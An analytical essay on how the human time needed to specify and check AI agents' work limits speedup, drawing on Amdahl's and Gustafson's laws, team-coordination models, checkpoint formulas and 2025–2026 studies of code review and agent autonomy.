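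The equivalent assumption was reasonable at Sandia. Gustafson found that, as a first approximation, the time for loading programs and other serial steps did not grow with the size of the problem. The researchers also chose to output only enough to follow a run's progress and see the final result. A physicist can look at one picture of a wave whether the grid behind it has 37,000 points or 38 million, but people usually cannot condense a hundred times as many software changes into one picture.

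The condition can be made exact by letting human time grow as the amount of work raised to a power g. If a job becomes k times as large, human time rises from H to k^g × H, and the ceiling on speedup changes from T/H to

(T/H) × k^(1 − g)

Human time stays the same however large the job is when g = 0, and grows in proportion to the size of the job when g = 1. The table starts from the 100-hour job with 10 hours of human time.

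| Time for a person alone | Ceiling if g = 0 | Ceiling if g = 0.5 | Ceiling if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 hours | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,600 hours | 160 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 hours | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

When the job is 16 times its original size, human time is 10 hours if g is 0, 40 hours if g is 0.5 and 160 hours if g is 1. The corresponding ceilings on speedup are 160, 40 and 10.

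The same exponent, g, affects how much a hundred agents can do in a week. If human time grows with the square root of the agents' work (g = 0.5), the person is busy for about 25 of the 40 hours, and the agents do 40 times as much as one agent did before. If human time grows in proportion to the agents' work (g = 1), the person is busy for almost 37 hours. Each agent then works for little more than three hours, and together they do 9.2 times as much. This equals Amdahl's speedup for the original week, so at g = 1 a bigger job does not raise his limit.

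The value of g probably depends on how a job grows. Someone who runs a tested analysis on 16 times as many documents may need hardly any more time to check it. Specifying 16 unrelated products for 16 customers would take roughly 16 times as long as specifying one. If the parts of a job affect one another, human time could grow faster than the work, and the ceiling would fall as the job got larger. Liang argues that g must be either 0 or 1, but this depends on assumptions that may fail for large jobs, such as a constant share of new decisions.

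Liang accepts Gustafson's argument for routine work. People can use agents to work through more familiar problems in the same time, which Liang calls "exploitation scaling", and because similar tasks share structure, a smaller proportion of the decisions are new. Liang does not think this helps with frontier research, where each step depends on understanding the one before. On this view, Gustafson's argument applies best to work that people already know how to specify.

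### How much larger the job becomes

The exponent g describes the human time that extra work requires, but not how much extra work people want. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, put Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas into a single one by adding a factor G for the growth of the parallel work:

Speedup = (s + (1 − s)G)/(s + (1 − s)G/N)

Here, s is the serial fraction of the original job. If G is 1, the job does not grow, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If G equals N, the parallel work grows as fast as the number of processors, and the result is Gustafson's scaled speedup.

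Sun and Ni focused mainly on jobs limited by a computer's memory, for which G can be larger than N. Four processors with four times the memory can hold matrices with twice as many rows and columns. Multiplying them takes eight times as much arithmetic, so the calculation takes twice as long even when the processors divide the work perfectly. Users accept the longer wait because they want the larger result.

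With agents, G may often fall between 1 and N. A company with a hundred agents might want only ten times as much work done. If 4 hours of human time are still enough, the agents finish their part in 3.6 hours and the whole job takes 7.6 hours, a speedup of 48. The company gets more work done and gets it sooner.

Sun and Ni assumed, as Gustafson did, that the serial part stays the same size when the rest of the job grows. This is often a fair simplification for computer programs. For delegated work, it means assuming that g is 0, so their formula is too optimistic whenever extra work needs extra checking.

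### Adding agents until people run out of time

Lorin Hochstein, writing on the blog Surfing Complexity in January 2026, expects Gustafson's observation to hold for coding agents. Hochstein bases this on the law of stretched systems, which says that people always end up running a system at full capacity. The law comes from cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and machines work together. A programmer who saves time with an agent will be expected to fill that time, and so will start other work and return when the agent needs an answer.

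Hochstein argues that people will keep adding agents until coordinating them becomes the bottleneck again. Coordination takes continuous effort, and Hochstein doubts that agents will take it over from people in the foreseeable future, despite experiments such as Gas Town.

How much they get done before reaching that point depends on g. If the person in the week that began with 4 hours of human time can work at most 40 hours, human time fills the week once the work has grown tenfold when g is 1, or a hundredfold when g is 0.5. Adding agents cannot raise either limit. Hochstein's forecast is compatible with a very large increase in output, and it fails only if g is 0 or people run out of things they want done.

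### Evidence that people take on more work

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 about their work with its Claude models. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem. In the company's usage records, 8.6% of tasks in its coding tool fixed "papercuts", small annoyances that people would normally leave alone.

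The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, specified that this meant work no one would have done if Claude hadn't. But respondents chose one of five bands, each 20 percentage points wide. If the reported average uses the middle of each band, the answers are consistent with an average anywhere from 17% to 37%.

Staff also reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive with it. Work that no one would otherwise have done therefore makes up about 16% of the total (27% of 59%). With a 50% increase, a third of what people now produce is extra. Roughly half of that extra output is therefore new work, and the other half is work that someone would have done later. This calculation mixes shares of work with shares of output, and all the figures are estimates by employees of the company that makes Claude. Still, Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law each seem to describe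 a substantial part of the gain.

The time people reported spending on tasks fits Gustafson's account better. On almost every kind of task, they spent a little less time and produced considerably more. Some people spent much more time than before, often because they had to clean up Claude's code or work out what it did.

Surveys of people outside the company also find that some people do new things with AI. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), 48% of the Claude users who mentioned an effect on productivity described a wider range of work, and 40% described greater speed. The respondents chose to take part, and a Claude model classified their answers. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) used a representative sample of American adults. Among employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, 21% had started new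 tasks because of it, and 27% said it had replaced some of their existing tasks.

The pressure to do more can come from an employer, as Hochstein expects. In Anthropic's larger survey, 10% of respondents who named a beneficiary of their productivity gains mentioned employers or clients asking for, and getting, more work. But people also take on more work unprompted. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of Berkeley's Haas School of Business spent eight months studying a technology company with 200 employees. According to Counts, they found that employees with AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked more hours of the day, often without being asked. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Willison (2026), a programmer who finds working this way exhausting, quotes their description of employees who ran several agents at once and revived tasks they had long put off.

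Gustafson's formula holds running time fixed, so a person who goes from 40 hours a week to 50 and produces 25% more has gained no speedup. If people handle extra agent work partly by working longer days, the increase in output will overstate how much more work each hour of their time can support.

### What the added work is worth

If people had good reasons not to do the extra work before, it may be worth less than the work they were already doing. Scaled speedup doesn't measure this difference in value. Sandia's largest wave simulation had 1,024 times as many grid points as one processor could handle, but this made the grid only 32 times finer in each direction. The scaled speedup was 1,020, meaning that one processor would have taken 1,020 times as long, but the physicists did not necessarily learn 1,020 times as much.

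METR (2026) makes the objection precise by separating three measures of the gain from AI, or "uplift". Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the tasks they did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the tasks they do now would take without it. Uplift in value is how much more valuable their work has become. If people divide their time as well as possible, and some simplifying assumptions hold, then

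uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Amdahl's speedup is a measure of the first kind, because it holds the job fixed. Gustafson's is close to uplift on new tasks, because it is based on how long the enlarged job would have taken one worker. The increase in value should lie between the two.

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 33%. The new ones would take 12 hours without it, an uplift of 50%. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises by 41%. These figures spread further apart when AI speeds up a task more. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes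 one, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and value rises by 124%.

Time saved overstates value most for tasks that people did not do at all before AI made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that the time saved on such tasks can exceed their value by any factor. Suppose someone would not spend ten hours on a task but is happy to spend one. The task must be worth between one and ten hours of their time, so the benefit is between zero and nine hours. Counting nine hours saved assumes the most favourable case. One of the paper's two authors began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Each might have taken months before, but the author had hardly ever made any, which suggests they were not worth much. The same may be true of many new apps that find few users.

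Technical workers seem to notice that AI speeds up their tasks more than it raises the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI made their tasks three times faster, but the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. It looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

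Extra tasks still add value when each is worth less than the earlier ones. The engineer who goes from four pull requests to eight gains even if the last four matter less. Some added work may be worth more than what people did before, since AI can make valuable projects possible that nobody could attempt. Still, lower value per task is a reason to expect a benefit well below the scaled speedup of 90 in the week with a hundred agents, even if 4 hours of human time were enough.

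When human time is scarce, a new task that needs an hour of checking has to be worth more than whatever else the person could have checked in that hour, however little the agent's work costs. People judge this using their own estimates of how much time AI saves, which can be badly wrong. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. Someone who makes the same mistake when choosing new tasks could fill a week with work that takes more human time than it is worth.

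## The case that checking can be shared among many people

Checking can often be split among people, unlike a serial step in a computer program, where each instruction needs the result of the one before. If agents have written ten separate reports, ten people can read one each and finish in about a tenth of the time a single reader would need. The formula T/(H + A/N) leaves this out.

### The hours that reviewers can share

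One person still has to do part of the human work. Someone has to set priorities, and when two pieces conflict, someone who understands both has to decide which one to change. Let U be the hours that must come from one person and D the hours that R reviewers can divide evenly among themselves, so that H = U + D. The speedup becomes

S = T/(U + D/R + A/N)

The speedup stays below T/(U + D/R) however many agents work on the job. Suppose one person must do 2 of the 10 human hours in the 100-hour job, and reviewers can share the other 8.

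| Reviewers | Time the human part takes | Ceiling on speedup | Speedup with 100 agents | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 10 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 hours | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 hours | 33 | 26 | 10 |
| 16 | 2.5 hours | 40 | 29 | 10 |
| No limit | 2 hours | 50 | 34 | 10 |

Eight reviewers raise the ceiling from 10 to 33, but no number of reviewers can raise it past 50, because the two undivided hours remain. Amdahl's law applies here, with reviewers in place of processors. A manager with eight reviewers would save half an hour by doubling their number and an hour by halving U.

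Sharing shortens the wait, but it does not reduce the total human time, which is 10 hours in every row. Reviewers who each spend an hour on this job have an hour less for something else. A company where everyone is already busy can finish one job sooner only by finishing another later. Eight people can check eight times as many tasks an hour as one person, but each person's limit stays the same.

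Sharing the checking usually adds hours, because a reviewer who did not specify the job has to learn enough about it to judge a part. If each of the eight reviewers needs half an hour for this, the human part takes 3.5 hours instead of 3, and the ceiling falls from 33 to 29. Total human time rises from 10 hours to 14.

U varies widely between jobs. A shop with 10,000 new product descriptions can divide them among as many readers as it likes. A contract with fifty clauses is harder to divide, because a definition in one clause can change the meaning of another, and a lawyer who reads only five clauses may miss a contradiction. Software lies between the two, depending on how well its designers have separated the parts.

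### Brooks's law

The best-known argument against dividing software work among more people comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360. He wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of people who already know the project, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Liang restates Brooks's law as communication overhead that grows with the square of the team's size. Five people form ten pairs who may need to talk to each other, and fifty people form 1,225.

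Coordination can limit a team even if the reviewers never speak to one another. Suppose that, in the 100-hour job, the person in charge spends six minutes per reviewer handing out a piece of the work and fitting it back in. With R reviewers, the human part then takes 2 + 8/R + 0.1R hours. Nine reviewers finish soonest, after about 3.8 hours, while twenty need 4.4 hours. This lowers the ceiling on the speedup from 50 to about 26, and adding more than nine reviewers lowers it further.

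### Liang's model of a team

Liang extends the model of human effort to a team of n people who each direct their own agents. Call the time from start to finish W. Then

W(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn

E is again the number of decisions in the job, and c is the human effort that each decision still needs once agents help. The team divides this effort equally. β is the cost of keeping everyone's intentions consistent. τ is how many times faster a person produces output with agents than without them, and γ is the cost of integrating one person's output with everyone else's. A larger team reduces cE/n but raises βn and γτn. The team finishes soonest when the falling part equals the rising part, which gives the best team size n* and the shortest time W*:

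n* = √(cE/(β + γτ))

W* = 2√(cE(β + γτ))

Liang worked out four cases for a job of 5,000 decisions, in units of the effort that one decision takes a person without AI.

| Agents | Human effort per decision (c) | Coordination cost (β + γτ) | Best team | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Twice the output | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 |
| Five times the output | 0.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 |
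| Ten times the output | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 |

As agents improve, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18. Liang calls this the AI-era Brooks's law and expects companies to move towards smaller, more independent teams.

Coordination is the smaller cause, although the name emphasizes it. The tenfold fall in c would by itself reduce the best team from 100 people to 32, because there is less human work to share. The threefold rise in coordination cost would by itself reduce it to 58. Liang also writes that the best team shrinks with the square root of the agents' throughput, τ. That would be right at high throughput if c stayed fixed, but in these four cases c equals 1/τ, so the team shrinks faster.

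The model is hard on companies that keep their large teams. The table compares teams without AI and teams with the best agents.

| Team size | Time without agents | Time with the best agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,003 | 108 |
| 10 | 505 | 65 |
| 18 | 287 | 55 |
| 50 | 125 | 85 |
| 100 | 100 | 155 |

Five people with the best agents finish slightly sooner than fifty people without any, a comparison that Liang also makes. But a hundred people with the best agents take 50% longer than a hundred people without them. This odd result comes from the term γτn. Liang reasons that people who produce ten times as much give their colleagues ten times as much to integrate. In this calculation, however, the job stays at 5,000 decisions. Agents produce the same total output in less time, so it is not obvious why the team should have ten times as much to integrate. If the agents' speed did not affect integration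 time, the fastest team with the best agents would have 29 people and finish in 35 units of time, and a team of a hundred would take 65.

Liang's prediction of smaller teams also depends on people wanting the same work done sooner, which Gustafson thought they rarely do. If a company instead responds to better agents by taking on a job thirty times larger, the best team is a hundred people again.

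Liang's two formulas are also slightly inconsistent. The formula for total human effort counts each pair of people once, but the formula for time assigns each person about twice their share of the resulting effort. Correcting this raises the best team sizes to 141 and 26 people without changing the ratio between them. Liang chose the values of β and γ instead of measuring them, so the team size of 18 is an illustration rather than a forecast. The model also assumes that the team can share all of the human effort. If some hours aren't shared, the job would take longer than the table implies and gain less from a large team.

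Although coordination causes problems in the model, its results support the case for sharing. One person without AI would need 5,000 units of time to do the job. The best team without AI is 50 times faster than that person, and the best team with the best agents is 91 times faster. Adding agents therefore less than doubles the speed already gained by sharing the work. Agents reduce human effort by much more, from about 7,500 units in total to 730.

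When people share the checking, Liang's shortest time rises with the square root of E, so a job four times as large needs a team twice as big and takes only twice as long. A company could therefore keep raising its speedup on larger jobs by hiring, even when one person working alone with agents could not, but the human hours it pays for would still grow in proportion to the job. This assumes that two colleagues need no more coordination on a large job than on a small one.

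### Measurements from software firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured what companies did when AI agents gave them more code to review. They used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records combine personnel data, calendars, code changes from services such as GitHub, and tasks from trackers such as Jira. They also show when each firm used the AI programming tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

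Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November 2026. The software writer Chris Woodruff summarised the new results in a blog post, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The results cover 445 million events from January 2021 to August 2026, and 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. A German podcast episode, Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the same figures for engineers and firms.

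The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted yet or never did, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. It isolates the effect of AI only if early adopters and the other firms would have developed in the same way without the tools. They find this plausible because firms must get security and legal approval and run trials before buying, and the time this takes varies for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. The comparison would still mislead if firms tended to reorganise their engineering teams at about the time they brought in agents.

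Woodruff reports that lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7% after firms adopted agents. Resolved Jira issues rose by 13.7%, an estimate that Chen and Stratton call borderline. An issue is a piece of work, such as a new feature or a repair, and normally counts as resolved once the code is in use. Finished work therefore rose by a little over a third as much as pull requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, that large gains in writing code led to smaller gains in released software.

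The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Code waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments on each change.

The 4 August version, which used data up to March 2026, had found smaller effects. Its review figures below come from an AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

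| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +14%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The most important difference is in finished work. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%, but their November estimate is above that limit. The newer data cover five more months, during which agents improved, but the sample of firms also changed, so better tools may not explain the whole difference. People who still cite the study as proof that agents add code without adding finished software are relying on the August version.

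Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become larger, in which case a count of them would miss part of the gain. For the August version, they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that the average had changed. They also looked at the earlier AI assistants, which suggest code while a person types. Lines of code had risen by 12% and pull requests by 5% with these assistants, but neither change was statistically significant. The assistants had no clear effect on resolved issues in either version.

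### What the reviewers did with more code

Firms responded to the extra code by moving people to review. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate a 22.7% fall in labour spent on coding and a 43.4% rise in labour spent on review. If all the hours that left coding went to review, engineers went from spending almost twice as long on coding as on review to spending about the same time on each. In the August version, the economists found no significant change in the number of engineers, so firms seem to have drawn most of the reviewers from their existing staff.

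Review labour grew about as fast as the amount of code. This is consistent with Liang's model, in which human time rises in proportion to the work, and far from Gustafson's assumption that the serial part stays the same. But some of the extra review may come from new rules rather than from the added code, and a firm that has just started using agents may check their work more closely than it will later.

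Most of the added delay seems to have been waiting. Review labour rose 43% and pull requests rose 36%, so each pull request received only about 6% more labour, yet took 56% longer to gain approval. The time after a reviewer had started also grew, but it probably includes waits for the programmer to make changes. If most of the delay was waiting, a modest number of additional reviewers might remove much of it, with everyone reading as carefully as before, because queues lengthen quickly when reviewers have little time to spare.

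In the study, reviews became slower and bug reports per developer did not change significantly, with the estimate pointing to slightly fewer bugs. More code could instead have led reviewers to approve changes without reading them properly. Two days before writing about the study, Woodruff had argued that most teams did this and that their software broke more often, but withdrew both claims after reading the findings.

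Woodruff also cautions that companies that pay for a service like Jellyfish may be more disciplined than most, and that Jira bug reports are weak evidence about serious failures, on which the study has no data.

### Who is able to review

Companies rarely treat reviewers as interchangeable, as the formula with R does. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, and that hiring alone therefore cannot solve the problem. If only three of a company's 300 engineers know its payment code, R is three for any change to payments.

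This is a reasonable inference, though the percentage only shows whom companies asked. They may choose people who know the code because those people are quickest, even when others could do the job with another hour of reading. To find out how widely companies can share review, researchers would need to measure how much longer unfamiliar reviewers take and how many more mistakes they miss. People also learn a system by reviewing changes to it, so a new reviewer who slows a team down this month may know the code by next year. The limit on R is therefore probably looser over years than over weeks.

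Rules can also limit R. Chen and Stratton interviewed 21 people, including a junior engineer whose project had only one senior engineer allowed to approve changes. According to Pipeline Mag, the senior engineer could look at the junior's work about once a week. After AI-generated code caused outages, the company had also begun requiring senior staff to approve such code. A rule like this moves hours from D to U, or at least leaves fewer people to share D. The delay may well be worth it if the rule prevents another outage, but the bottleneck is then partly the company's choice.

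Worse drafts could also be slowing reviewers down. In the August version, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%, while pull requests did not become significantly larger. Pipeline Mag infers that agents' drafts need more repair, and that adding reviewers may therefore treat the wrong problem. Some of the increase may also reflect stricter standards for AI-generated code, as in the junior engineer's company. Better drafts would reduce the total hours of review, which adding reviewers cannot do. But several people can share long reviews as well as short ones, so more reviewers would shorten the wait whatever its cause.

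### Two projections to 2031

Chen and Stratton used their model of software production to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, as Amdahl's law predicts when only one stage gets faster. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%.

Output would then be 2.8 times as high as with review at its current pace. A firm that could not make its reviewers faster might try to reach the same output by adding more. As a rough guide, it would need nearly three times as much review labour, plus the time reviewers spent learning the code and consulting one another. Review labour has risen by only 43% so far. Sharing could probably cover part of the difference, but a firm with a fixed number of engineers would soon run out of coding hours to shift to review.

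Both figures assume that trends will continue for five years, though agents have changed a great deal in one. Woodruff is more concerned about how managers will respond to the figures. A company can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that make a change easier to understand. It can also approve more changes automatically or set a target for approval times. Approval times fall either way, so managers may need months to discover that nobody understood the code.

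### arXiv's cap on submissions

An organisation with too much to check can also accept less. arXiv, the largest server for research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, did this on 1 October 2026. It now limits each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time, in every subject.

Expert volunteers moderate arXiv by checking that each paper is suitable for the site, meets basic scholarly standards and is in the right category, but they do not referee its results. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) wrote for arXiv that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and that AI tools have called that limit into question. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than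 one for every five papers. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" that would give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and procedures.

This kind of checking should be unusually easy to share. A moderator can usually judge one paper without knowing what a colleague decided about another, so U is small compared with D. But submissions doubled in two years, so arXiv would have needed twice as many moderators to keep each one's workload the same. It depends on volunteers with advanced degrees, and its difficulty is finding enough of them rather than dividing the work among them.

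Open-source projects have made the same choice. Ronacher says the project Pi automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers do not already trust, and sometimes stops taking contributions for a while. More generally, when one stage of production becomes much faster, Ronacher advises slowing what enters the next stage until people can handle it.

A cap on submissions saves reviewers' time by making submitters choose what is worth reviewing. A scientist with five finished papers has to decide which two to submit first, and may drop the weakest. But the cap delays three of the five papers even if all are good, while still allowing a hundred people to submit two bad papers each. Avasthi (2026) points out that rejected papers also count towards the limit, and objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time moderators have rather than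 how much science people are doing.

So far, the cap has not had that effect. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can get round it by taking turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expected. It also doesn't limit how many people submit one or two papers a month. In October, the first month under the new rule, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with an average rise of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the policy, but the moderators had more papers to check than before it began.

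## The case for larger tasks, fewer checks and checks by machine

Adding reviewers divides the hours of human work among more people but does not reduce the total. People can reduce the total by letting an agent do more work before each check, or by having a program do some of the checking.

### Human time and task size

Part of what a check costs has little to do with how much work there is to look at. The person has to write instructions, open the result and recall what the agent was supposed to do, and this takes about as long after one hour of agent work as after ten. Reading the result takes longer when there is more of it. Suppose each task takes f minutes of human time whatever its size, plus c minutes for every hour the agent works. If tasks are k hours long, each hour of agent work takes

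f/k + c

minutes of human time. The table uses f = 10 and c = 3. The last column applies these costs to the 100-hour job, in which agents do 90 hours of work, and assumes that the job needs no other human time.

| Task size | Human time per task | Human time per agent hour | Ceiling on speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 5 |
| 3 hours | 19 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 11 |
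| 10 hours | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 17 |
| 30 hours | 100 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 20 |
| 90 hours | 280 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 21 |

Ten-hour tasks need less than a third as much human time per agent hour as one-hour tasks. Going from ten hours to ninety saves less than one more minute per agent hour, and no task size brings the total below three minutes. The fixed time per task exceeds the reading time only for tasks shorter than f/c, which is 3 hours and 20 minutes here. In longer tasks, most of the human time goes to reading, and making tasks larger doesn't reduce the reading time per agent hour.

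The ceiling on the 100-hour job therefore depends partly on how someone divides the work, even with the same agents and reviewer. But unless c is zero, human time eventually grows in proportion to the work again (g = 1), however large the tasks become.

### How long an agent can go without a check

Liang's paper includes a formula for how often a person has to check an agent's work to keep mistakes from building up. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k steps contain no mistake is p to the power k. Someone who wants this chance to be at least R has to check every

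k = log R/log p

steps, rounded down. The table uses R = 0.8, as Liang does.

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps between checks | Checks in a job of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 22 | 455 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 45 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 4 |

When mistakes are rare, the formula gives an interval between checks of close to 0.22/(1 − p), so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can go about ten times as long without a check. This contradicts Liang's remark that checks become rarer "only logarithmically" as agents improve.

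The remark follows an observation that Liang takes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, say) takes roughly the same engineering effort. If so, the interval grows exponentially with effort, and three more nines make it a thousand times longer. The effort needed to reach a given interval, not the interval itself, grows logarithmically, which is much better for people who want fewer checks.

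Liang is right that, for any given agent, the number of checks is proportional to the number of steps. But the number of checks per job need not grow as jobs get longer, because agents also improve. If jobs become ten times longer in the time agents take to gain another nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example), the number of checks stays the same.

In another model in the same paper, the agent drifts from what the person wants by a small random amount at each step. The typical total drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so if σ is the typical size of one step's error and δ is the most drift the person will accept, someone has to step in about every δ²/σ² steps. Halving σ quadruples this interval, so in this model too the need for checks falls quickly as agents improve.

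Both models can be too optimistic, because mistakes are often connected. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may carry out every later step perfectly and still produce the wrong thing. A target of 80% is also low, since one stretch in five contains a mistake that the person has to find. Raising the target to 95% cuts the interval from 22 steps to five for an agent that is 99% reliable at each step.

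### Young's formula

Liang's formula keeps the risk of a mistake constant but doesn't measure whether the checks are worth doing. Engineers who run long computations have a similar problem. A program that runs for days may crash, so it saves its state from time to time and restarts from the last save. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each crash. In 1974 John Young published a formula for the best interval between saves.

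Suppose a save takes f minutes and the computer crashes once every M minutes on average. Saving every k minutes costs f/k minutes per minute of work. A crash destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs about k/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when

k = √(2fM)

For delegated work, f is the fixed human time for a check, and M is the average time an agent works before it makes a serious mistake. A crash destroys the work since the last save, and a mistake spoils the work that follows it, up to the next check, but the average loss is half an interval in both cases. The reading time c drops out of the calculation because it is the same per hour however often the person checks.

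If f is 10 minutes and the agent makes one serious mistake in 20 hours, the best interval between checks is about 2.6 hours. If mistakes become ten times rarer, it is 8.2 hours. The interval grows only about threefold because some of the added reliability goes toward losing less work. The chance of a mistake in each interval falls from 12% to 4%, whereas Liang's rule would keep it at 20%.

Young's formula measures saves and crashes both in computer time. A check takes a person's time, but a mistake mostly wastes an agent's, which usually costs less. If a minute of the person's time is worth four minutes of the agent's, the best interval between checks doubles to 5.2 hours.

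Other differences favour checking sooner. A crash is obvious, and restarting from a save takes no thought. With an agent, someone has to find the mistake and work out which later steps depend on it. If they can't, and the agent has to redo all the work since the last check, the best interval in the original example falls from 2.6 hours to 1.8. The formula also assumes that every check finds every mistake. A missed mistake that reaches a customer does far more harm than the loss of a few hours of an agent's time.

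### Evidence that tasks are getting larger

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, has the best public data on how long people leave agents alone. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, based on a Claude model's classification of the sessions.

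If sessions contained the same amount of work throughout, the average stretch between interventions grew by about 50%. But sessions may have changed, and a count of interventions doesn't measure how long each one took.

Among all users, the longest turns also became longer. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by a person. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out, which suggests to Anthropic that people were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. It fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

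The median turn, however, stayed at about 45 seconds. Most people were still using the agent in very short stretches, where the fixed time each check takes matters most. Some could probably have saved time with larger tasks, although a 45-second turn is often a quick question that doesn't need to be larger.

Users can remove checkpoints and still supervise an agent. New users let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble. Watching also takes time, which a count of approvals does not include.

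OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a shift in the unit of knowledge work from single exchanges to long delegated tasks. The company has since estimated how often agents complete such tasks unaided for its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

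| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise in the success rate. Researchers who learn which tasks agents fail at can raise the rate by doing those tasks themselves.

The figures also allow a rough test of the assumption that agents make mistakes at a constant rate. If we take the middle of each range, a six-hour task is like two three-hour tasks in a row. At a constant rate of mistakes, an agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks should succeed at 21% of six-hour ones (0.46 squared), but OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35%. In March they succeeded at 13%, compared with 5% by the same calculation.

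Longer tasks therefore fail less often than Liang's formula predicts. This may be because agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes, because some tasks are too hard for an agent regardless of length, or because researchers choose long tasks more carefully.

Whether the longer tasks saved human time depends on how much of it each attempt took. In October, an attempt at a three-hour task produced an average of 1.4 hours' worth of finished work, counting failures as zero, while an attempt at a six-hour task produced 2.1. If both took the same human time, the longer task was about 50% more productive in October, but only 13% more productive in March. If the longer task took twice as much human time, the shorter one was the better choice in both months.

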